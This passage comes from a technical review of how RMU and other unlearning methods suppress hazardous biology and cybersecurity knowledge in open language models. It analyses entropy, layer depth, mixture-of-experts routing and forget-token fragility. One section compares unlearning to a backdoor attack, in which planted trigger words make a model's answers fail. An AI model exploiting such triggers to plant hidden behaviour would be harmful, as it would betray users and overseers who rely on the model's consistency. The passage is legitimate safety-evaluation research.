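*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* provides the most direct figures, comparing next-token distributions before and after RMU in four open models. The table shows its results on WMDP prompts. The last column is the total probability of all tokens outside the most likely few.

| Model | Entropy | Equally likely tokens with that entropy (arithmetic) | Top probability | Probability outside the top tokens |
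|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1.963 → 3.875 | 4 → 15 | 0.621 → 0.542 | 0.007 → 0.142 |
| Yi-34B | 1.841 → 4.212 | 4 → 19 | 0.575 → 0.343 | 0.002 → 0.099 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.434 → 7.288 | 22 → 156 | 0.279 → 0.151 | 0.077 → 0.313 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.645 → 5.572 | 13 → 48 | 0.369 → 0.239 | 0.043 → 0.158 |

All four models become less certain, which supports the confidence account's conclusion, though not its derivation. RMU raised entropy much more on WMDP prompts (by 1.9 to 2.9) than on MMLU prompts (by 0.1 to 0.5).

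The distributions are far from flat. Zephyr-7B ends up with an entropy equivalent to about 15 equally likely tokens out of 32,000. Its most likely token still has an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.406 for the original Zephyr-7B on ordinary MMLU prompts. The two sets of prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but 0.54 is not unusually low for this model.

The paper's formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so the conversion to numbers of tokens assumes that the entropies are in bits. Bits seem likely because the same table lists a divergence between distributions of 0.864, and the maximum with natural logarithms is 0.69. The divergence values may be unreliable, though, because they are supposed to measure distance from the original model, yet the original models themselves have values between 0.35 and 0.61 on WMDP, where we would expect zero. If the entropies are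 in natural units instead, Zephyr-7B goes from 7 equally likely tokens to 48, which is still a tiny fraction of its vocabulary.

Zephyr-7B's entropy doubles while its top probability falls by only 0.08. The last column suggests why. *What Should LLMs Forget* includes a bound on how much entropy the unlikely tokens can contribute. If they share a total probability $\varepsilon$, their contribution is at most about

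$$\varepsilon \log_2 V + \varepsilon\,|\log_2 \varepsilon|.$$

For Zephyr-7B, this is 0.15 bits before unlearning and 2.5 bits afterwards. Entropy rises by 1.9 bits, so the unlikely tokens alone could account for nearly all of the increase. If they do, one token is still clearly the most likely at a typical step, but a good deal of probability has moved to thousands of tokens that used to have almost none.

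The added probability on unlikely tokens matters when a program samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. If each of 30 independent steps has a 14.2% chance of picking one of these tokens, the chance that at least one appears is 99%. With the original 0.7%, it is 19%. Greedy decoding never picks these tokens, so it should hide this part of the damage.

These figures are averages, so an entropy of 3.9 bits could mean that every step has about that value, or that the output distribution is almost certain at some steps and almost flat at others. The gap between the two largest logits would help distinguish these cases, but none of these studies reports it for RMU.

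### Models that forget with great confidence

Unlearning with NPO can make a model more certain of its output. In the same experiments on WMDP prompts, NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's entropy to 0.001 and raised its top probability to 1.000. Llama-3.1-8B ended with an entropy of 0.000, and Yi-34B with 0.468. Qwen2.5-14B's values after NPO are identical to its original ones, so either training failed or that row contains an error. These results do not fit the general claim in *What Should LLMs Forget* that existing unlearning methods consistently raise entropy on forgotten knowledge.

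NPO can also produce gibberish. *Leak@k* (2025) shows an NPO model replacing sensitive information with a string of symbols in one WMDP example and breaking down into incoherent text in another. The two papers used separately trained models, but together their results suggest that a model can write nonsense while it assigns almost all the probability to one token at each step, so incoherent text is poor evidence of a flat distribution.

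### What do near-chance answers show?

Multiple-choice accuracy has the same weakness, because a model can score near chance whether it gives the four answer letters equal probability or puts most of the probability on the same letter every time.

*Leak@k* adds a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The test ranks the options by the probability of their content, not of their letters. These are the percentages of questions on which each option came first:

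| Model | A | B | C | D | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 | 12.4 |
| After RMU | 9.6 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 62.5 |
| After NPO | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 94.2 |

The RMU model chooses the fifth option, which states a lack of knowledge, in 62.5% of cases, but the wording of the options may explain this more simply than the model recognising its own ignorance. The fifth option is an everyday English sentence, while the others tend to be technical phrases from biology. A model with damaged predictions for biological text will assign the everyday sentence a relatively high probability, whether or not its activations represent a lack of knowledge. NPO, which directly lowers the probability of hazardous text, raises the figure to 94.2%.

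We can't learn much from the even split among the other four options either. Ranking by content ignores the letters, so any model would produce a fairly even split if the questions' writers had shuffled the options well. The percentages also show only how often each option ranked first, not by how much. To find out whether RMU leaves the letters tied, we would need to know how often each letter wins under the usual scoring and by what margin.

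### Repeated words and blank lines

After RMU, Zephyr-7B can repeat itself when it writes freely. Its answer about drug resistance in influenza was almost all line breaks. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* includes a similar answer from Yi-34B to a question about a hypothetical imitation of plague. The answer begins with fragments such as "The on; Hypothetical, on answer" and ends by repeating the word "Answer".

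Such answers are part of a broader pattern. A classifier that saw only the text could distinguish the unlearned Zephyr-7B's replies to WMDP questions from the original model's with 91% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For Yi-34B, the researchers also used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 3,000 replies, which is how hard the text was for GPT-2 to predict. RMU clearly changed the distribution of scores on WMDP questions but left it about the same on MMLU questions. These scores measure GPT-2's uncertainty about the finished text, not Yi-34B's uncertainty while generating it.

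Whether repetition is compatible with a flat distribution depends on how the program chose the tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. If the logits barely change from one step to the next, the model writes the same token every time, even when it is only slightly more probable than thousands of others. Repetition under greedy decoding therefore shows that the same token stays ranked first, but not how far its logit is above the rest.

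With random sampling, a long repetition is strong evidence against a flat output distribution. A run of 20 line breaks has a 50% chance of occurring only if each line break has a probability of about 0.97. If each had a probability of 0.54, Zephyr-7B's average top probability, such a run would occur about once in 220,000 attempts.

The distribution may also change as the text grows. Language models tend to continue repetitions, because attention heads can copy what followed the last occurrence of a token. A model might start a hazardous answer with a fairly flat distribution, produce a line break almost by chance, and then give each further line break a higher probability. The string of unrelated words that Zephyr-7B produced for a question about processor exploits looks more like the result of a persistently flat distribution, or of one whose most likely token changes at every step. Measuring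 entropy at each position would show whether this happens, whereas the MaxLogit experiment pools all 30 positions.

Yi-34B's answer also counts against the proposition's assumption that every activation is $c\,u$ plus noise unrelated to the text. Under that assumption, the model couldn't favour words from the question over any others, but its answer contains "Hypothetical" and "Answer", which both appear in the prompt. Some information about the prompt's wording therefore reached the output. The model may have copied the words through attention to early tokens that the vector didn't reach, or the vector may have dominated the activations without erasing their content.

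### Uncertain output and intact knowledge

Even a perfectly flat output distribution would not show that the model has lost the knowledge. In the earlier example with four letters, dividing all the logits by ten left the distribution nearly flat, but the model still ranked the right answer first. The output also depends on the last steps of the computation, which can fail to use information that earlier activations contain.

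Jung and colleagues examined 14 unlearning methods for image classifiers on two standard sets of small images and found that the features of the forgotten images generally remained separable by class. A classifier can therefore give every class a similar probability while its internal features still distinguish the classes well. The networks in the study are much simpler than language models, and RMU was designed for a different setting, so the result doesn't show that RMU leaves knowledge intact. But it does mean that researchers can't use entropy to rule that out. They have to examine the activations themselves, as Li and colleagues did with linear probes.

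## At which layers and strengths does misdirection fail?

According to the norm account, RMU's target vector degrades answers because it is long compared with the model's original activations. The vector has a fixed length $c$, but activations lengthen with depth. If the account is right, RMU should work at early layers, where activations are shorter than $c$, and fail at later layers, where they are longer.

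If flooding causes the damage, it should fade as activations grow past $c$ rather than stop abruptly at one layer. With $c = 6.5$, content keeps a share of 0.29 after normalisation if its length is 2, 0.71 if its length is 6.5, and 0.98 if its length is 30.

### The same vector at 29 layers

Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, editing each layer from 3 to 31 in turn with $c = 6.5$. Each time, they trained the edited layer and the two layers below it. RMU was effective at layers 3 to 10 and ineffective from layer 11 on.

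They also tracked the norm of the activations on hazardous text. At the early layers, the norm started below the coefficient of 6.5 and climbed steeply toward it during training, but from layer 11 on it started above 6.5 and stayed where it was. They concluded that the forget loss fails to converge when the norm already exceeds the coefficient.

The approximate match between the two boundaries is some of the best evidence for the norm account. The measurements average activations over the tokens of a passage, which shortens them, so activations for individual tokens probably exceed a length of 6.5 before layer 11. "Effective" also covers a wide range of scores. A stronger version of the method lowered biology accuracy by a further 13.1 points on average across layers 3 to 10, so ordinary RMU must have averaged at least about 37% in those layers, well above chance.

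The sweep also can't separate the effect of activation norm from the effect of how many layers remain after the edit. Activations have larger norms at layer 25 than at layer 7, but an edit at layer 25 also leaves only six later layers to disrupt, instead of 24.

### Why didn't the long activations shrink?

It is odd that the norms did not change during training, because the loss penalises activations that are too long as well as too short. An activation of length 30 is far from a target of length 6.5, so training should have shortened it.

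Repeating the earlier squared-error calculation with content of length 30, again at right angles to the target, suggests an answer.

| Length of the content | Squared error at the start | After adding the vector | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 4 | 91% |
| 30 | 942 | 900 | 4% |

At length 30, nearly all the error comes from content already in the residual stream, which the three trained layers would have to cancel token by token.

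By the same numbers, the norm can look flat even if training added the whole vector. With content of length 30, adding the vector would raise the norm only to 30.7, which would be hard to see on a plot. The activation would turn by 12 degrees, compared with 73 degrees at length 2, so RMU could write its vector perfectly at a late layer and still barely disturb the layers above. The cosine between the activations and $u$ would show whether the vector was there, since it would be about 0.21 with the vector and near zero without it.

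All of this is inferred from the loss rather than observed, and it doesn't explain why the measured norm didn't fall. Because of the averaging, that norm mostly reflects content that the tokens share, which a fixed vector could cancel.

It is also unclear which norm the researchers measured. Dang states in his thesis that the activations come from the MLP module, which may mean the MLP's own output rather than the whole residual stream. In that case, the trained output matrix would produce the entire vector, with nothing carried over from earlier layers, and training could shorten it just by shrinking the matrix's columns. That would make it harder to explain why the norms didn't change.

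### Making the vector longer

If a vector of length 6.5 is too short for the deeper layers, a longer one may work better. Dang tried coefficients of 6.5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 on Zephyr-7B. Larger coefficients made WMDP accuracy fall faster and further, as the norm account predicts, but they also significantly reduced MMLU accuracy.

A simple model of the two losses explains why general knowledge suffers. Suppose the trained neurons write a fraction $x$ of the target vector on hazardous text. They also fire a little on Wikitext, where they write $\lambda$ times as much. Leaving out the original content, the total loss is

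$$\mathcal{L} = c^2(1 - x)^2 + \alpha\,\lambda^2 x^2 c^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$x^* = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\lambda^2}.$$

Training settles on the same fraction of the target vector whatever its length $c$, so the amount that leaks into harmless text grows in proportion to $c$. With $\alpha = 1200$ and a leak of 1%, the model writes 89% of the target vector on hazardous text. On harmless text, it writes a vector of length 0.06 when $c = 6.5$ and 0.89 when $c = 100$. If the harmless content has length 2, these are disturbances of 3% and 45%.

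The retain loss therefore limits the leak relative to the target, while the harm to MMLU depends on the leak relative to the harmless activation. The coefficient has to be large enough for the target to overwhelm hazardous content, but small enough that the leak doesn't overwhelm harmless activations. The formula implies that a longer vector won't help if the neurons separate hazardous from harmless text poorly. With a leak of 10%, the model writes only 8% of the vector, however long the target is.

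### A target that grows with the activation

Adaptive RMU, a variant that Dang and colleagues introduced to fix the failure at deeper layers, provides a sharper test of the norm account. It replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiple of the activation's own norm in the frozen model, so the target becomes

$$\beta\,\big\|h^{(l)}_{\text{frozen}}\big\|\,u.$$

The researchers tried $\beta$ at 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5. If the model adds a vector five times as long as the content, the content's share falls to 0.20 after normalisation and the activation turns by 79 degrees. These numbers don't depend on the layer, so if relative length were all that mattered, Adaptive RMU should do equal damage at every layer.

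At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU did slightly more damage than ordinary RMU, leaving accuracy at 23.7% on WMDP-Biology, 26.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 55.0% on MMLU. At layers 11 to 31, biology accuracy averaged 15.6 points lower than with ordinary RMU, which confirms that the fixed coefficient was part of the problem. But if ordinary RMU left the score near the original 63.7% at those layers, Adaptive RMU would still have averaged about 48%.

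Results for three other open models, all from 2023 and 2024, show that the effect is uneven. The fourth column of the table gives the number of edited layers, out of 29, at which the model lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

| Model | WMDP-Biology, original | Lowest score | Layers with more than half the advantage lost | Score at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8 | 25.4 (layer 14) | 21 | 64.8 |
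| Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 24.5 (layer 8) | 18 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 | 27.8 (layer 6) | 13 | 70.4 |

By this count, Adaptive RMU works at most layers of Yi-6B and Mistral-7B but at fewer than half the layers of Llama-3-8B. At some of the layers where it works, it also lowers general performance. At layer 11 of Mistral-7B, biology accuracy fell to 27.6%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.7% to 35.1%.

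Still, the successes at middle layers are evidence against the explanation that norms stayed static in the earlier sweep because 500 steps are too few to write a long vector so deep in the model. For an activation of length 30, Adaptive RMU's target has length 150. Training may not have come close to that length, but at layers 11 to 15 of Yi-6B it changed the activations enough to lower biology accuracy to between 25% and 28%.

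### What relative length leaves unexplained

Misdirection fails at irregular depths. On Llama-3-8B, biology accuracy was 36.0% with an edit at layer 9, then between 62.8% and 65.2% at layers 10 to 13. It fell again to about 35% at layers 17 and 18, returned to 60.8% at layer 20 and dropped to 33.7% at layer 21. On Yi-6B, misdirection fails at a single layer in the middle of a range where it otherwise works.

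| Model and edited layer | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, original | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| Yi-6B, layer 7 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 56.5 |
| Yi-6B, layer 8 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| Yi-6B, layer 9 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 71.2 | 43.9 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 13 | 65.2 | 35.2 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 21 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 60.8 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 67.3 | 44.1 | 58.7 |
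| Mistral-7B, layer 3 | 28.0 | 42.1 | 54.5 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 4 | 28.9 | 41.9 | 57.2 |

Noise sensitivity falls with depth in the original models, which might explain a steady decline toward the output but not these reversals.

At layer 3, Mistral-7B lost 93% of its advantage over guessing in biology but only 10% in cybersecurity. Both subjects had the same $\beta$, retain weight and trained layers, so the difference must come from the texts and how the model responds to them. Llama-3-8B showed the opposite pattern at layer 13, losing 46% of its advantage in cybersecurity and 13% in biology, so we can't explain the difference by saying that one subject is easier to damage in general.

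Differences in the leak $\lambda$ between layers would explain this, because layers need not have equally selective neurons for virology and exploit code. If a layer's best neurons leak 10%, the model writes 8% of the target. With $\beta = 5$, that vector is 0.38 times as long as the content and turns the activation by only 21 degrees.

This explanation also fits how the edits fail. At layers 10 to 13 of Llama-3-8B, MMLU stayed within a point of its original value, as it would if the model had hardly written the vector. But MMLU would also have stayed steady if the model had written the vector only on hazardous text and the later layers had still worked despite it. Measuring activation norms during these runs would distinguish the two cases. Adaptive RMU also fails at nearly every layer when it is trained with retain texts that resemble the forget texts, which further supports the explanation.

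The failure at layer 8 of Yi-6B is harder to explain. That run trained layers 6, 7 and 8, so it shared two trained layers with each of the successful runs at layers 7 and 9. Neither activation length nor the number of selective neurons should change so sharply at layer 8 and then change back at layer 9. The paper reports one score per layer, without repeats, so this may be a run that went wrong, perhaps because of an unlucky random vector. Repeating the run with several vectors would take little compute, and doing the same for Llama-3-8B would show how many of its reversals are real.

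A separate set of runs makes it less likely that all the irregularities are due to chance. Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to try to remove knowledge of high-school economics from Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 58.0% on the subject. Accuracy fell to between 22% and 29% with edits at layers 5 to 9. It was 58.3% with the edit at layer 16, 21.4% at layer 21, and close to the original from layer 26 on, except at layer 28, where it was 50.0%. The edit at layer 21 was hardly selective, since it also lowered accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects from 58.9% to 30.3%. But the rise and fall in the middle layers resembles that of Llama-3-8B, even though the model and subject are different.

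### Why the last layer resists

Editing layer 31 had almost no effect on any of the three models in the first table, although the target vector was five times as long as the activation. The structure of the model suggests two reasons why the edit would have little effect even if training does write the vector at that layer.

Layer 31 is the last layer, so no later attention can bring in the vector from earlier tokens. The vector therefore affects the answer only if the model writes it at the token from which it predicts the answer letter. That token is usually part of the formatting, such as the colon after "Answer". Training used scientific papers and code, so the last layer's neurons may never have learned to write the vector at such a token.

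Second, only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix still process the activation, and neither has a computation left to derail. An added vector shifts each letter's logit by a fixed amount. To change the answer, the shift has to differ between letters by more than the content does. Write $\delta$ for the length of the difference between the unembedding rows for A and B. The content, of length $n$, contributes $n\,\delta\cos\varphi$ to the gap between their logits, where $\varphi$ is its angle with that difference. A vector of length $5n$ in a uniformly random direction typically contributes

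$$\frac{5n\,\delta}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.08\,n\,\delta.$$

If we ignore the learned gains, normalisation divides both contributions by the same number, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The content therefore still determines the answer when $\cos\varphi$ is above about 0.08. RMU's non-negative vectors would lower that threshold to about 0.04 if the entries of the difference average out to zero. By the last layer, the model has normally finished turning its activation toward the letter it will choose, so $\cos\varphi$ should often be above the threshold there.

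This reasoning is consistent with the weak effect of a random vector at layer 30 in *Beyond Forgetting*. It also adds a condition to the norm account, since a long vector can degrade answers only if it is followed by enough layers that still contribute to the answer.

### Models with many experts

All these layer-by-layer results come from dense models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, in which every token passes through the same MLP at each layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many smaller networks, called experts, at each layer and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to two such models and trained all their parameters, including the routers.

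| Model and method | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, original | 41.9 | 59.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU on one selected expert | 25.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU on one random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RMU | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RMU on one selected expert | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RMU on one random expert | 27.2 | 51.8 |

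RMU easily degraded the hazardous answers, but it failed because it also degraded much of the general knowledge. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the problem to the routers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, text on a narrow subject mostly goes to about six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer. As unlearning proceeds, the routers send that text to other experts, so training damages experts that had little to do with the subject. This shift occurs even when the routers' weights stay fixed, because changes in one layer alter the next router's input. But they measured the shift with gradient ascent, not RMU. RMU may cause a similar shift, since a long added vector would dominate a router's input, but this has not been shown.

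*SEUF* addresses this by training only the expert that is most active on the forget set, along with its router, and adding a loss that keeps the router choosing that expert. This preserved most of the MMLU score in both models. Compared with training the selected expert, training a random one degraded hazardous answers much less on Qwen1.5-MoE but slightly more on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If RMU worked by erasing knowledge from the expert that holds it, a random expert should be less effective in both models. If it works by swamping the activations with a random vector, any expert that fires often enough on hazardous text can add that vector.

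Mixtral-8x7B is also a mixture-of-experts model, and Li and colleagues used misdirection to lower its scores on hazardous questions while its MMLU score fell by 1.1 points. The architecture alone therefore doesn't make the method fail. They trained weights in only a few layers, which may explain much of the difference.

### Forgetting one address among many

RMU performs poorly when the target is a particular string rather than a subject. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) tried to make Llama-3-8B and GPT-J-6B forget memorised email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers. They scored each method by how far the string's rarest tokens fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. A score of 0 means the tokens stayed at the top, and 100 means at least one left the top hundred. RMU scored between 12 and 15 on Llama-3-8B and between 16 and 20 on GPT-J-6B.

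Despite the low scores, RMU did change the models. Llama-3-8B could reproduce only 33% to 42% of the memorised strings it was supposed to keep, though its MMLU score barely changed. Ashuach and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best balance between forgetting the targets and keeping the other strings, so stronger settings might have removed more of both.

We would expect this if selectivity is the limiting factor. Neurons that respond to one email address also respond to others, so the leak $\lambda$ is close to 1, and no choice of layer or coefficient will confine the vector to the right address.

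## Why are harmless questions affected too?

Overall MMLU scores make RMU look more selective than it is. Most of the benchmark's subjects have nothing to do with pathogens or hacking, so a large drop in one or two related subjects barely changes the overall score. *Position* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024) lists Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B by subject. Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but accuracy fell further on ordinary exam questions in subjects close to the forget set: from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, about what guessing would give, from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security, and from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology.

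### What the loss encourages

RMU's forget loss counts every token of a hazardous passage, including harmless ones near something dangerous. A neuron that fires on the name of a virus helps lower the loss whether the sentence describes a laboratory method or gives the date of an outbreak. The retain loss partly protects words such as "the", which occur in both the forget and retain sets, but it doesn't protect technical terms that occur only in the forget set.

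We should therefore expect the model to react at least partly to words rather than to hazardous meaning. Attention also lets it use context, but training does little to make it use context when the word alone is a good enough signal. A single forget-token in a harmless question could then trigger the vector and degrade the answer.

A model that had lost only the hazardous knowledge wouldn't react this way. Thaker and colleagues illustrate this with TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, by asking about two authors in one prompt. A model trained without any data on the first author invented an answer about him but still named the second author correctly. A model that had learned to refuse questions about the first author refused the whole prompt.

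### One wrong answer replaced

To test RMU, Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct.

The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, probably because the new option is easy to rule out. The RMU version lost 28% overall and nearly 30% on college biology, which left it close to chance. These must be percentage points, since a relative fall of 28% would have left it at about 41%. Thaker and colleagues also tested a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which trains a model against deliberately chosen disturbances of its activations. This version scored below chance in every category they tested.

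*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* repeats the test on Zephyr-7B and extends it to other unlearning methods. In a sample question about compression of the facial nerve, the right answer is "paralysis of the facial muscles", and one of the wrong answers has been replaced with "SARS-CoV-19" (the main text gives the term as "SARS-CoV-2"). The table shows accuracy in percent, with WMDP averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

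| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the planted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| RSV | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| NPO with a retain loss on output probabilities | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 |

In both studies, a forget-token harmed the unlearned model but not the original. The RMU model lost 9.5 points here, about a third of the drop Thaker and colleagues found. The models came from separate training runs, and how strongly an RMU model reacts to a given word may vary a lot from run to run. Small differences in the wording or choice of questions may also have contributed.

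The planted term damaged the NPO model far more than any of the three models trained with random vectors, even though NPO has no target vector. So this kind of fragility doesn't require a large random vector. Any method that trains a model to behave differently on one set of texts could teach it to treat a few words as a sign that a text belongs to that set.

"SARS-CoV-2" is also close to a worst case for RMU. The retain set, Wikitext, dates from 2016, and the virus was named in 2020, so the retain loss never penalised the model for reacting to the term, however harmless the context. Adding a few recent encyclopedia articles about the pandemic to the retain set would be an easy way to test how much of the damage comes from this gap.

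### Is it a keyword filter?

Thaker and colleagues argue that the usual tests favour methods that act as classifiers, sorting questions into those to forget and those to keep. They trained a simple classifier on top of Llama-2-7B with half of the WMDP and MMLU questions, then used it to filter the other half. Accuracy fell to 31.7% on WMDP-Biology and was 54.1% on MMLU, compared with 31.2% and 57.1% for RMU, so in biology these benchmarks can barely distinguish RMU from a filter. The filter was less effective on cybersecurity, where accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 28.2% for RMU.

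When the classifier was trained instead on the papers and web text of the WMDP training sets, it sorted the test questions no better than chance. One proposed explanation is that articles differ too much in format from multiple-choice questions. RMU trains on similar articles, but its effect carries over to the questions. If a model trained with RMU reacts to individual words, that would help explain the difference, because a virus has the same name in a paper and in an exam. A classifier that judges a whole text at once may rely on the text's format instead.

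However, the model doesn't react equally to every word in the forget set. The perturbation study took two-token phrases from the WMDP forget sets and measured how close each was in meaning to the document it came from, by comparing their vectors from Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. Phrases closer to their document did more damage when inserted in MMLU questions. We would expect this if the retain loss protects general vocabulary but not a field's specialised terms.

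Longer phrases also lowered accuracy more. With the most typical phrases planted, the RMU model's MMLU accuracy was 52.7% for two tokens, 48.3% for four, 44.6% for eight and 41.8% for sixteen, compared with 57.0% for unaltered questions. The results don't include the original model's scores on these questions, so some of the decline might occur in any model that has to read a long, irrelevant option. But the steady decline suggests that evidence of a hazardous subject builds up over several tokens, whereas a pure keyword filter would react fully to the first match.

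The position of the planted term should matter too. Attention carries the disturbance only to later tokens, so a term in option D does not affect the activations for the question or the first three options. A term in option A can also disturb the activations for B, C and D. If the vector causes the damage, accuracy should be lowest when the term is in A. Both studies placed the term at random, so sorting their existing results by position would test this without new training.

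### Unlearning as a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, someone adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that a particular trigger makes it misbehave. Without the trigger the model works normally, which makes the attack hard to notice. The perturbation study argues that unlearning does much the same thing by accident:

| Backdoor attack | RMU |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | Forget set |
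| Trigger | Forget-tokens |
| Output that the attacker wants | Activation close to $c\,u$ |
| Clean examples | Retain set |

An attacker usually designs the trigger and decides where to place it in each example. RMU leaves the forget texts unchanged, so training determines which of their features become triggers. The model only learns to replace useful activations with useless ones when the trigger is present. According to the paper, it doesn't acquire a new malicious ability.

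The comparison explains why ordinary tests miss the problem, since few MMLU questions contain a trigger. It also implies, as the paper states, that unlearning suppresses knowledge under certain conditions rather than erasing it. But fragility to forget-tokens isn't enough to show this, because the same training run could permanently erase the knowledge and also teach the model to react badly to certain words.

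A successful backdoor normally produces the attacker's chosen output almost every time. The RMU model in the table still answered 47.3% of the altered questions correctly, so the trigger often failed to cause a wrong answer. Either the model produced the vector only in some contexts, or the later layers could often answer correctly despite it. The backdoor comparison doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it describes only what the edited layers learn in training.

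### The theorem on the change in output

To describe what happens after the trigger, the paper models it as noise. Let $z$ be the activation of a harmless question at the edited layer of the unlearned model, and $z'$ its activation when the question contains a forget-token. The paper assumes that

$$z' = z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I),$$

where $\epsilon$ is small. If $f$ stands for the rest of the model and $J$ for its Jacobian at $z$, a first-order expansion gives

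$$f(z') - f(z) \approx J\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\,J J^\top).$$

The forget-token therefore shifts the output randomly, and the shift varies more when $\eta$ is larger. Dang and colleagues' derivation for hazardous prompts has the same form, but it expands around the target vector instead of the harmless question's activation.

This is hard to reconcile with the training loss. Dang and colleagues assume that every token's activation on hazardous text is $c\,u$ plus a small error. If a forget-token triggers the same learned response, its activation should move toward the same fixed vector each time. The change would then be neither small nor centred on zero, so a first-order expansion would probably be inaccurate.

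The two assumptions also imply different effects on the model's loss on the right answer. To first order, zero-centred noise changes the loss by $g \cdot \epsilon$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $z$. This change is positive as often as it is negative, so the forget-token should help the model about as often as it hurts. Accuracy could still fall, because when the model starts well above chance, random changes spoil a correct ranking more often than they repair a wrong one. But such noise would push accuracy toward chance, not below it. Thaker and colleagues' adversarially trained version scored below chance, which suggests that the planted term pulled it away from the right answer, perhaps toward the planted option. Counting how often each model chose that option would show whether this happened.

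The paper supports its assumption by measuring how the activations at layer 7 change when an MMLU question contains the planted term. It projects these changes onto their first two principal components, the directions in which they vary most. In every unlearned model, the projected changes are roughly normally distributed and centred near zero.

This check is weaker than it seems. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the average from the data first, which removes the fixed shift we want to detect. If the analysis did so, the cloud would be centred on zero whatever the average change was. Tokens before the planted term don't change, so including them would also pull the centre toward zero. Two components out of 4,096 also show only a small part of the change.

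Still, the single cloud is some evidence against a large fixed vector at many tokens. If only half the tokens received a vector of length 6.5, there should be two clusters, even after subtracting the average. One cloud is easier to explain if the vector is much shorter than 6.5 on these questions or appears at only a few tokens. The model may write most of it at the planted term itself, and attention can then carry it to the answer.

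Averaging the raw changes would be a much better test. For each of 1,000 questions, the test would measure the change at the last token of the planted term and subtract the change at the same position when the term is a harmless one of similar length. Averaging these differences would shrink independent noise of length 6.5 to about $6.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.2$, whereas a fixed vector would keep its full length. The cosine between the average and $u$ would then show whether the fixed vector is the one from training.

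Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as $c$ increased in RMU, or as the scaling factor increased in Adaptive RMU. This already gives some support to the fixed-vector explanation. The paper presents the trend as confirmation of its theorem, but the theorem doesn't contain $c$, so it predicts the trend only with the added assumption that a longer target makes the noise larger. If the forget-token triggers the target vector itself, the trend follows directly. Larger coefficients also lower MMLU accuracy without any planted term, so the effect should be measured by the gap in accuracy between altered and unaltered questions.

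### Adding noise to the retain targets

The same paper proposes a remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA). For RMU, RNA adds a random vector $\delta$ to the frozen model's activations in the retain loss, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_{\text{updated}} - (h_{\text{frozen}} + \delta)\big\|^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I).$$

The training program draws a new $\delta$ each time. Everything else stays the same, and the finished model answers questions without added noise.

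| Zephyr-7B | Altered MMLU, without RNA | Altered MMLU, with RNA | WMDP, without RNA | WMDP, with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3 | 56.6 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| RSV | 48.8 | 56.4 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| NPO with a retain loss on output probabilities | 29.4 | 48.0 | 27.2 | 27.7 |

Noise recovered about 40% of the accuracy that RMU lost on the altered questions, relative to the original model's 59.8%. It recovered 81% for Adaptive RMU and 69% for RSV. Accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions changed by at most half a point. Adding more noise improved accuracy on the altered questions only up to a certain level, after which it fell again.

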